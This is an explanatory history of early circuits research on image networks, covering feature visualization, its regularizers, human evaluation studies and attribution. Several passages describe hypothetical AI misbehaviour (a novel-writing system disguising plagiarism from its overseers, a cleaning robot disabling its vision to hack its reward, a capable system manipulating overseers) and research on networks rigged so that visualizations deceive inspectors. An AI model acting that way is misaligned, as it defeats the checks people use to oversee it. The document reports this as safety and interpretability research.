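# How circuits research began: the bet that trained neural networks can be understood, 2017–2021

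## Why neural networks were thought to be unreadable

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure sets from examples. Circuits research is the attempt to work out from those weights what the program computes. It began between 2017 and 2021 with a small group around the machine learning researcher Chris Olah, first at Google Brain, then at OpenAI and finally at Anthropic, an AI company Olah co-founded. The group published mostly in *Distill*, an online journal. They bet that a trained network contains parts a person can identify and algorithms a person can follow. The field that grew out of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability.

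Many researchers would have bet that trained neural networks could not be understood. Their reasons are easier to judge with some idea of what a network contains.

### How an image network computes

The early work dealt almost entirely with networks that classify images. Such a network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for brightness or three per pixel for color. Its basic computing element is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products and a learned constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step, max(0, total), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output is the neuron's activation.

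Suppose a neuron covers a three-by-three patch of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 10. Its weights are −1 for the left column, 0 for the middle and +1 for the right, and its bias is 0.

| Each row of the patch | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 (dark to bright) | 3 × (−1 + 0 + 9) = 24 | 24 |
| 5, 5, 5 (uniform) | 3 × (−5 + 0 + 5) = 0 | 0 |
| 9, 5, 1 (bright to dark) | 3 × (−9 + 0 + 1) = −24 | 0 |

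The neuron responds to a vertical edge that is brighter on the right. Someone could have worked that out from the nine weights alone, without running the program. Doing so would be a small example of circuits research.

In a convolutional network, the kind discussed here, the same nine weights slide across the whole image and give one activation at every position. This operation is called a convolution, and the resulting map of activations is called a channel. Since the weights are the same everywhere, circuits researchers count the whole channel as one neuron. A layer consists of many such neurons, and the next layer takes their maps as input instead of pixels. A small grid of weights again connects an earlier neuron to a later one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read such a grid position by position: activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one where the weight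 is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative.

If the first two layers both use three-by-three grids, a neuron in the second depends on a five-by-five patch of the image, called its receptive field. A third such layer would widen the receptive field to seven by seven. Many networks also shrink the maps between layers by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighborhood ("max pooling"), which makes receptive fields grow faster. The final layer turns its inputs into a probability for each class.

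ImageNet is the collection of labeled photographs on which researchers trained and compared these networks. Its 2012 training set holds 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*). In that year's contest, a convolutional network had an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.1 percent for the runner-up, and interest in the method revived. Google built InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, to classify ImageNet images in 2014, and it became the main network studied in early circuits research. Distill gives its size as around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

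### A program that nobody wrote

Nobody chooses the weights of a neural network. During training, the network classifies a batch of labeled images, and backpropagation calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error. All the weights then shift a little in the better direction, and the process repeats with the next batch. Zeiler and Fergus, two researchers at New York University, trained their network by going through the ImageNet training set 70 times in batches of 128, which took about twelve days on a single graphics card. Engineers design the arrangement of the layers and the training procedure, but not the edge detectors or whatever else the network contains by the end. Dario Amodei, another founder of Anthropic, credits Olah with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built" (Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*).

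This is why neural networks are often called black boxes, meaning that nobody can explain how they get from inputs to answers. The phrase is a little misleading, because anyone who has the file can print every weight and, for any image, every activation. But the numbers have no labels to explain what they mean. Nine weights on nine pixels are easy to read, whereas a working classifier has millions of weights, and those beyond the first layer connect to other neurons whose meaning is just as unknown. Amodei recalls that the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could solve this problem.

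Zeiler and Fergus complained that without knowing how and why their models worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes the years before 2013 in much the same way. Without that knowledge, researchers also couldn't tell much from a high test score about what a network had learned. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell an old story, which may be only a parable, about an army network that told Soviet tanks from American ones remarkably well. Researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. Taylor and colleagues add an example that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them from his own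 laboratory, where a classifier for insects on microscope slides had learned to rely on the size of the bubbles in the slide, which varied with the day of preparation.

Adversarial examples made neural networks look even harder to understand. These are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong, frequently with high confidence. The edge neuron above shows one way this can happen. If we add 0.1 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract 0.1 from every pixel with a negative one, the weighted sum rises by only 0.6. But a color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a neuron with weights of size 1 on all of them would gain about 15,000 from the same faint change. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014, though it is not the only one.

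The discovery was discouraging for anyone who hoped to read networks. If invisible noise can make a network label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich, then what the network has learned about buses seems to have little to do with what people mean by the word. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who described the effect in 2013, argued in the same paper that single neurons are no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons.

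### First looks inside

Some researchers had been looking inside neural networks anyway. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the Université de Montréal used a computer search to find the input that would activate a given neuron most strongly. Their method starts from some image, calculates for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats. Unlike training, it keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. They worked with deep belief networks, an older design, and others later applied the idea to convolutional networks. Zeiler and Fergus pointed out that the search needs a carefully chosen starting image, and that a single best image does not show how far the input can vary before the neuron stops responding.

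Their own method ran a real photograph through the network, picked one activation in one layer and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, until they reached pixels again. Max pooling has no exact inverse, since it throws away all but the largest value, so they recorded where each largest value had been and put it back there on the backward run. The result was a faint fragment of the photograph, containing the structure that had set off the chosen activation.

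They did this for the nine images that most strongly activated each neuron, and found that later layers responded to more complex features. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and color. Those in the third responded to text and to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The projections sometimes corrected a first impression. For example, the nine images for one fifth-layer neuron had nothing obvious in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

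According to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), the main weakness of such work is that the interpretation usually depends on researchers looking at the pictures and deciding what they see. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to all the evidence in the 2013 paper. Zeiler and Fergus displayed a random selection of neurons, which makes it less likely that they had chosen only the ones with appealing pictures. They also ran tests that did not rely on visual judgment. In one, they slid a gray square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the neuron that had seemed to respond to the face became much less active, and the network classified the picture as "tennis ball" instead. In another, they masked the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the fifth layer's activations changed.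 On their scale, where lower means more consistent, masking the left eye scored 0.069 and masking random parts of the picture scored 0.107. Five pictures are not many, but the difference suggests that the layer had learned to represent eyes without being explicitly trained to.

The pictures also revealed obvious defects in the first two layers of the 2012 contest winner, including a lack of medium-sized detail, and a redesign with smaller filters in smaller steps classified images better. So by 2013 there was decent evidence that at least some neurons respond to things people have names for. The method traced one activation in one photograph back to the pixels, but it did not explain how a dog-face neuron comes to respond to dog faces, or what the weights compute in general.

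DeepDream, which Olah and others at Google released in 2015, drew wide attention to what happens inside a neural network. The program ran a photograph through the network up to some layer, altered the picture to strengthen whatever activations were already there, and repeated the process. A cloud that weakly activated a dog neuron would gradually turn into a dog. Olah and colleagues recall that the landscapes full of eyes and snouts caused great excitement. But the pictures were hard to use as evidence, because the program strengthened an entire layer at once and it was difficult to tell which neuron had contributed what. Olah has said that it took about two more years to understand what DeepDream meant and how to make it a scientific tool.

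Olah later recalled that in 2013 nobody expected much progress on understanding vision models, and many people thought that really understanding them was impossible. By his account, he spent most of his first three years or so on approaches that came to nothing, such as visualizing very small networks. He brought this up while defending the prospects of his research, and his account probably understates the range of opinion at the time. Zeiler and Fergus clearly thought that the situation could improve. There was also what Distill calls the original narrative of deep learning, in which each neuron builds a more abstract, meaningful feature out of the ones below it. Many people repeated that narrative, but hardly anyone had checked it neuron by neuron.

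### Opacity in the alignment literature before 2017

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including very capable ones, to do what the people who build and use them intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes it as the problem of creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. A system that nobody can read is a worry because its developers can test what it does but cannot check why it does it. Alignment researchers knew this well before circuits research existed, but they worked mostly on other things.

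The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one center of the field. Its 2014 agenda aimed at a formal theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would now spend about half its time on a second agenda, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, which contains the tank parable. Its premise, which Taylor set out in a talk reproduced in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), was that future general AI might plausibly share many qualities with present-day machine learning. The other half of MIRI's time stayed with the formal theory, which it hoped would allow strong guarantees at a time when the most successful machine learning techniques were "often poorly understood". The formal work responded to opacity by looking for better foundations, and it left existing networks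 as they were.

Taylor and colleagues discuss opacity in the new agenda under informed oversight, the third of its eight problems. They imagine a system that writes novels. It might plagiarize and disguise the copied text with simple rewriting, and a human judge much more intelligent than the system could still miss this, because some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect. An overseer who could examine the system's internal reasons would be better able to judge the work than one who saw only the finished book. They note that neural networks are "powerful but opaque". They cite the early visualizations, including those of Zeiler and Fergus, as preliminary techniques, and call more transparent systems "a good first step".

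MIRI's researchers thought transparency could help but doubted that it would be enough. A highly capable system might manipulate its overseers or get around them, and the researchers thought no existing work dealt with that case. For further research, they suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the books that a story draws on, and rewarding it for informative reports. This would improve the system's output without anyone examining its internal workings.

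The agenda did not get far. Taylor explained why in a 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. The problems were very difficult, and the team had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition of how to make progress. They did not lend themselves to pure theory, which Taylor preferred, since it was often unclear what would count as a solution. Taylor had also come to think that some of the essential problems were philosophically confused as well as mathematically hard. Taylor did not list the unreadability of neural networks as a reason. The team had not been trying to understand networks, so the post is poor evidence that alignment researchers had tried to do so and failed.

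The other agenda of 2016 came from within machine learning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five ways a learning system might cause accidents and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going through it is quicker, or, if its reward depends on seeing no mess, shut off its own vision. It might learn to exploit the easily obtained signals that stand in for careful human judgment, try something dangerous to learn from it, or fail in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. Opacity is not one of the five, but it is related to several of them. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot may need a neural network to recognize the abstract concepts in its reward, and that adversarial examples can fool such a network. They also warned that a safety check that relies on a trained network may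 fail silently on unfamiliar input.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments on side effects, reward hacking, oversight and exploration. Nearly all of them take place in toy environments and video games, where a researcher can score what the agent does without examining the network's weights. Yet Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors, had already spent about three years trying to find out what happens inside networks. A full written case that this work could help with alignment did not appear until 2019.

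## Feature visualization (2017): drawing what a neuron responds to

DeepDream strengthened whatever a whole layer responded to, so nobody could tell what each neuron had contributed. Two years later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, narrowed the method to one neuron at a time, generating an image that makes a chosen neuron fire strongly. They published such images for every neuron in InceptionV1 and released their code as a library named Lucid. Google Research (2017), in an announcement also titled *Feature Visualization*, described how the pictures progressed from edges in the early layers through textures, patterns and parts to objects in the late ones. Zeiler and Fergus had seen a similar progression in fragments of photographs, but the new pictures were generated without starting from a photograph.

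### From noise to a picture

The method is Erhan's search of 2009 with better engineering. It starts from random noise, and the quantity it maximizes is called the objective. Backpropagation calculates how each pixel affects the objective. The list of these effects is the gradient with respect to the image, and every step follows it:

new image = old image + step size × gradient

The edge neuron from the previous section has weights of −1, 0 and +1 for its three columns. If every row of the starting patch is 4, 7, 5, the activation is 3 × (−4 + 5) = 3. For this neuron the gradient equals the weights, so each step darkens the left column, brightens the right one and leaves the middle unchanged. Eventually the left and right pixels reach their limits and every row is 0, 7, 10. The activation is then 30, and the patch shows an edge. The 7 in the middle is left over from the starting noise, because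 that column has a weight of 0. For a neuron deep in the network, the gradient passes through all the earlier layers and changes as the image changes.

The choice of objective determines what the picture is about.

| Quantity to maximize | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| One neuron's activation at a single position | The feature at one place in the image |
| One neuron's activations at all positions | The feature across the image (most of the article's pictures) |
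| The squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer responds to, as in DeepDream |
| A class's score before its conversion to a probability (the logit) | The network's evidence for that class |
| A class's probability | The class, but usually less clearly |

Maximizing a class's logit gives a different picture from maximizing its probability. If three classes each have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 33 percent. Lowering the other two logits to 0 raises the first class's probability to 79 percent, although its own logit, the network's evidence for that class, has not changed. A picture made to maximize the probability may therefore leave out signs of the other classes instead of showing more of the first. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures from logits, though they say this may be because probabilities are harder to optimize.

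Optimizing an image takes more effort than searching the dataset for photographs that activate the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that the effort is worthwhile because optimization separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the causes. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a neuron responds to. A generated image starts without either, and the program adds only what raises the activation. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) used the method on a neuron that fired for photographs of dogs. The neuron might have been detecting heads, only snouts, or a kind of fur that grows on heads. The generated image combined a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which favored the explanation that the neuron detected heads.

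### Getting rid of the noise

In practice the simple recipe fails because it produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron very strongly. Some of what the neuron detects tends to appear if the program runs long enough, but the patterns dominate. They seem closely related to adversarial examples.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they suspected the operations that shrink the maps between layers. Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the position that held the largest value. A convolution that moves a three-pixel-wide filter two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between only once, so the gradient alternates between strong and weak. Over thousands of steps, this alternation builds up into a checkerboard.

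Researchers had tried many regularizers, which restrict the search to more natural images. The most direct ones penalize high frequencies, meaning brightness that changes back and forth over a few pixels. The program can subtract the differences between neighboring pixels from the objective (a total variation penalty) or blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, because those are abrupt changes in brightness too. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, helps a little.

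Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. A pattern that excites the neuron only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, but a dog's ear remains recognizable. Even small random movements worked very well.

Researchers can constrain the picture more strongly with a learned prior. They train a second network on real images, for example a generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and then search over those numbers instead of over pixels. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it makes it hard to know which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the generator.

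These methods differ in how strongly they regularize the image. With no regularization, everything in the image is there because it excites the neuron, but the image looks nothing like the inputs the network receives in use. With very strong regularization, the method becomes similar to searching the dataset, and the misleading correlations return. A generator trained only on eyes in faces may well draw the face around an eye, even if the neuron responds only to the eye. Stronger regularization therefore makes the image more readable but weaker as evidence of what causes the neuron to activate.

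The article's main technical contribution was a different way of taking gradient steps. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes of light to fine stripes, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert adjusted these strengths instead of the pixels, and scaled them so that every frequency had equal energy. Fine waves are weak in natural images, so they received smaller scale factors. A scale factor of s multiplies both the wave's gradient and the effect of each adjustment on the image by s, so a plain gradient step changes the image in proportion to s². A fine wave with a tenth of a broad wave's scale factor therefore grows a hundred times more slowly when their ordinary gradients are equal. The researchers also measured how colors vary together in the training images and removed that correlation.

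This is called preconditioning. It changes the route the search takes but not which images are the best possible. It might merely speed up the search, since the activation kept rising as the researchers allowed exponentially more steps. But with all other regularizers turned off, preconditioning also seemed to reduce the fine patterns, so it may steer the search toward different images. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

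"Feature Visualization" made most of its pictures with preconditioning, random movements and 2,560 steps of Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

Nobody derived these settings from a theory of what a correct picture would be. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, a philosophical essay, objects that researchers kept the changes that made the images more intelligible to them. If so, intelligible images cannot confirm that neurons are intelligible, just as a scientist who tries analyses until one is significant has not tested the hypothesis. The essay accepts the method as exploratory research and suggests that the images show the most intelligible part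 of what a neuron does. The objection is good if the pictures are the only evidence, but weaker against a specific guess about a neuron that someone then checks in another way.

### One neuron, several pictures

A neuron may respond to several things that look different, so even a perfect picture of its strongest stimulus can mislead. Earlier researchers had started the search for a stimulus from varied photographs, or clustered the activations of the training images and made one picture per cluster. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which gives a higher score when the images differ from one another.

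The term needs a measure of how similar two images are to the network. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix G from the activations of a layer. The entry for neurons i and j is

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (activation of i × activation of j)

It is large if the two neurons tend to be active in the same places. Since the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together and discards where they are. The program then writes each matrix as one long list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The diversity term is the negative of the sum:

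diversity = − sum over all pairs of images a ≠ b of cosine(G for a, G for b)

Suppose there are just two neurons, one for fur and one for stripes. Two images with fur in different corners have the same Gram matrix, so their similarity is 1 and moving the fur doesn't improve the score. An image with only fur and one with only stripes have a similarity of 0. Images score well only if they differ in content and still activate the chosen neuron.

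For one neuron in a middle layer, the ordinary visualization contained eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reader would reasonably have concluded that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, but all of them had a fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported the idea that the neuron responds to fur texture, and one of them showed a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur.

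For another neuron, the diverse images showed several kinds of ball. However, the diversity term can introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes, and it did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. In some cases the images had no common theme, as with a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

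### Are single neurons special?

Feature visualization works for combinations of neurons as well as single ones. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations for an image are a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of this space, and a weighted combination of neurons is a direction. Researchers could visualize any direction, so they could test whether individual neurons are easier to interpret than random directions.

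In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued that individual neurons are no more meaningful than random directions, which are random weighted combinations of neurons. Starting with a network trained on handwritten digits, they picked out the held-out images that most strongly activated a given neuron, then did the same for random directions. In both cases the selected images shared recognizable properties, such as a rounded stroke at the upper left. If they were right, we learn little about how a network divides up its work from finding a neuron that looks meaningful.

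In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual impressions with a count of how many distinct visual concepts matched at least one neuron in a layer of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest. They then rotated the layer's axes at random, and the count fell. If a layer had one neuron for dogs and one for cars, a 45-degree rotation would produce two new units that each mix dogs and cars. A rotation can be undone exactly, so the rest of the network, once adjusted, computes the same outputs as before. The drop therefore shows that interpretability doesn't depend only on the information in the layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version, reports a significant drop after a complete rotation both for a network trained on scenes and for one trained on ImageNet.

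This is better evidence than a few rows of similar-looking images, since people are good at finding a common theme in almost any group of pictures. But the count depends on a fixed list of concepts, and the labels can be wrong. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) mentions a neuron that the method matched to cats but that appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

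Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's experience was broadly consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They gave no rates, and they had chosen the random directions in their figure because those looked interpretable. They also found that some combinations of neurons gave sensible results. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. But they wrote that they had almost no clue how to find meaningful directions, or whether there were any.

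Neurons might be expected to be somewhat special because the ReLU acts on each one separately, so the network's design distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions. Researchers now say such a layer has a privileged basis. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, features in such a layer can line up with neurons but need not. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tests whether later layers can learn to undo a random rotation, and concludes that the choice of axes matters but that no single choice is necessary for the same accuracy. By the time of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Olah's group generally thought of features as directions, and a neuron is one possible direction.

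### Asking people to predict activations

A good explanation of a neuron should help someone predict what will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this at the University of Tübingen in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and chose the one they thought would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The reference images were synthetic ones made with the 2017 method in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. The researchers had intended the photographs as a simple baseline.

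The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 percent correct for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as publications often show, they were correct about 65 percent of the time with synthetic images and 73 percent with photographs.

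People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. Neurons that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had selected as especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the published examples were not badly unrepresentative. Overall, the visualizations helped, but less than ordinary photographs did.

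The test arguably favored photographs, because participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that users want to know how a network behaves on natural images, but the test still did not address the claim about causes. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, someone who wrongly believes it responds to whole faces will usually pick the right photograph anyway.

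Comments on this first study, including some from Olah, helped prompt a second, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), according to its project page. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, the other where it reduced it least. Participants looked at nine reference images and chose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows what makes the neuron fire should be able to tell which square hides it.

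The study had 323 online participants and more than 12,000 trials. With synthetic images, participants were right 67 percent of the time. With photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, they scored 66 to 67 percent. Participants with no reference images scored 60 percent. Simple rules that ignore the neuron, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, reached 63 percent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

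This is evidence against the idea that synthetic images give people special insight into what causes a neuron to respond, but it is weaker evidence that the images are uninformative. Even with blurred photographs that directly showed the part that mattered, people were right only about 67 percent of the time, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the task. The squares had a fixed size and could not always cover the relevant part neatly. Accuracy also varied a lot between neurons and tended to be higher when the effects of the two squares differed more.

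### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could change a network's visualizations without changing what it does. They took a neuron F in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. This is an easy distinction, since a visualization looks unnatural at every step from noise to finished picture. With a large constant k, the rest of their circuit amounts to

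B = max(0, D − k × E)
C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Visualizing A therefore produces donuts, although A responds only to feathers in photographs. The researchers did this for the whole final layer and could make each neuron's visualization show another neuron's picture or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because the classifier distinguished photographs from visualizations correctly 99.5 percent of the time.

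A second trick needed no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that are inactive at the levels photographs reach and take over at higher levels. In another network, ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Both tricks require control of the network and add parts that an inspector might notice. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a way to manipulate the pictures by further training alone, without conspicuous changes to the network's design. A regulator should therefore not rely on visualizations of a network that someone else trained.

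Ordinary networks have no fooling circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated pictures for the classes in the final layer and compared the activations that these pictures and real photographs caused in every earlier layer. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats were about as similar to generated cats as to photographs of pizza. The scores rose only in the last third. This is a serious problem for pictures of whole classes, which the study chose because everyone knows what a class neuron should respond to. The study did not repeat the comparison for neurons in the middle layers, which matter more for circuits research.

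A visualization shows at best where a neuron's activation is highest or lowest, and two neurons with the same extremes can differ on any other input. For example, if the three weights of +1 in the edge neuron's right column are changed to 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from top to bottom, optimization still produces the same picture and the same maximum of 30. But a patch that is black except for a top right pixel of 10 activates the original neuron at 10 and the altered one at 28.

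Geirhos and colleagues prove that for general neural networks, no method based only on a neuron's extremes can guarantee a better prediction of its activation on a new image than always guessing the midpoint. The same holds for piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks. These worst-case results do not show that visualizations of trained networks are usually wrong, and they do not cover someone who also looks at photographs or weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm hypotheses, and always together with other methods.

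### Pictures as variable names

The circuits researchers had said something similar from the start. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualization alone would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding". In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compared a visualization to a variable name in a program, which is easier to remember than a number but does not describe everything the variable does. They also judged neurons by photographs and by their connections to the layers before and after. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues shared the worry about extremes, since a neuron might behave quite differently when it fires weakly. They saw "no substitute" for looking at its responses to real images.

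This reply answers much, but not all, of the criticism. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues still gave visualization a specific role alongside other evidence. They wrote that it "establishes a causal link", while photographs test how the neuron behaves in practice. In the 2021 experiment, however, participants who saw synthetic images and photographs together did no better than those who saw either alone. But those participants had a few seconds per trial and no access to the weights. None of these studies showed that a researcher who had spent weeks studying a neuron had reached the wrong conclusion about it.

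### Newer ways of drawing features

The 2017 method works less well on newer and larger networks, where it often fills the image with repeated fragments. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real images as a guide instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. It collects image patches that activate the neuron strongly and records the activations they cause in earlier layers. It then adjusts the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution, by sorting both lists of values and reducing the difference between them. This discourages repetition, because an image crowded with copies of one object would contain too many high values. *VITAL* also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron, so that grass behind a bird does not end up in a picture of a beak. People in two user studies found the results easier to understand than those of older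 methods, although the method still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

Other work has applied the same method to new targets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. *SALVE* (2025) describes visualizing such features much as in 2017, starting from noise, penalizing total variation and applying random transformations. For features illustrated with photographs instead, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that an early feature may be active in a single small patch of an image, so the strongest-activating patches are more informative than the strongest-activating whole images. The method has also been used in neuroscience. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports generating images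 from a neural network model of the human visual system and using them to alter activity in volunteers' brains.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the old trade-off between natural and strongly activating images into a formula. They start from the probability p(x) of each natural image x and the activation s(x) that it causes, and draw images with a probability proportional to

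p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

If β is 0, the feature has no effect and the results are ordinary images. At β = 1, the odds of getting an image with an activation of 2 rather than one with an activation of 0 rise by a factor of about 7.4, and higher values of β favor strong activation more. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, this distribution stays as close as possible to that of natural images. They applied the method to features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and used a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to supply p(x). Because a diffusion model is a learned prior, it is still hard to tell how much of each picture comes from the feature and how much from the generator.

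## Building Blocks and Activation Atlas (2018–2019): from single neurons to maps of a layer

A visualization may show that a neuron responds to floppy ears, but not whether the neuron mattered when the network labeled a particular photograph "Labrador retriever". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributed to the answer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mapped the activations that a million photographs cause in one layer. Both studies used InceptionV1.

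### One photograph in one layer

For a single photograph, a layer's activations form a block of numbers, with two dimensions for the position in the image and one for the neuron. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 neurons produces 100,352 numbers. The 512 numbers at one position are its activation vector, which represents what the layer has detected there.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues sorted the activations in each vector by size and paired each one with a visualization of its neuron, calling the result a semantic dictionary. Google's 2018 announcement of the work, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, explains that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means little even to an expert, but anyone can make sense of a picture of a floppy ear. Labeling neurons with words would have been simpler but would have lost detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear neurons, which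 appear to differ in the length and droop of the ear and in what surrounds it.

Neurons rarely fire alone, so the researchers also visualized combinations of them, optimizing one image for the activation vector at each position. Arranged in a grid, these images show which features the layer detected in each part of the photograph. The researchers scaled each image by the overall strength of the activations at its position.

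### Tracing the effect on the answer

The attribution method was simple:

attribution = activation × change in the class's logit per unit of activation

Backpropagation supplies the second factor, the gradient. Suppose three positions in a photograph of a dog have these activations:

| Position | Floppy-ear neuron | Brown-fur neuron | Grass neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
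| Edge of the ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If each unit of ear activation raises the Labrador logit by 0.5, each unit of fur raises it by 0.2 and grass has no effect, the middle of the ear contributes 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4. The edge contributes 1.2 and the lawn contributes nothing. Adding by neuron instead gives 3.0 for ears and 0.6 for fur. Both sets of totals add up to 3.6, but neither shows how much each feature contributed at each position.

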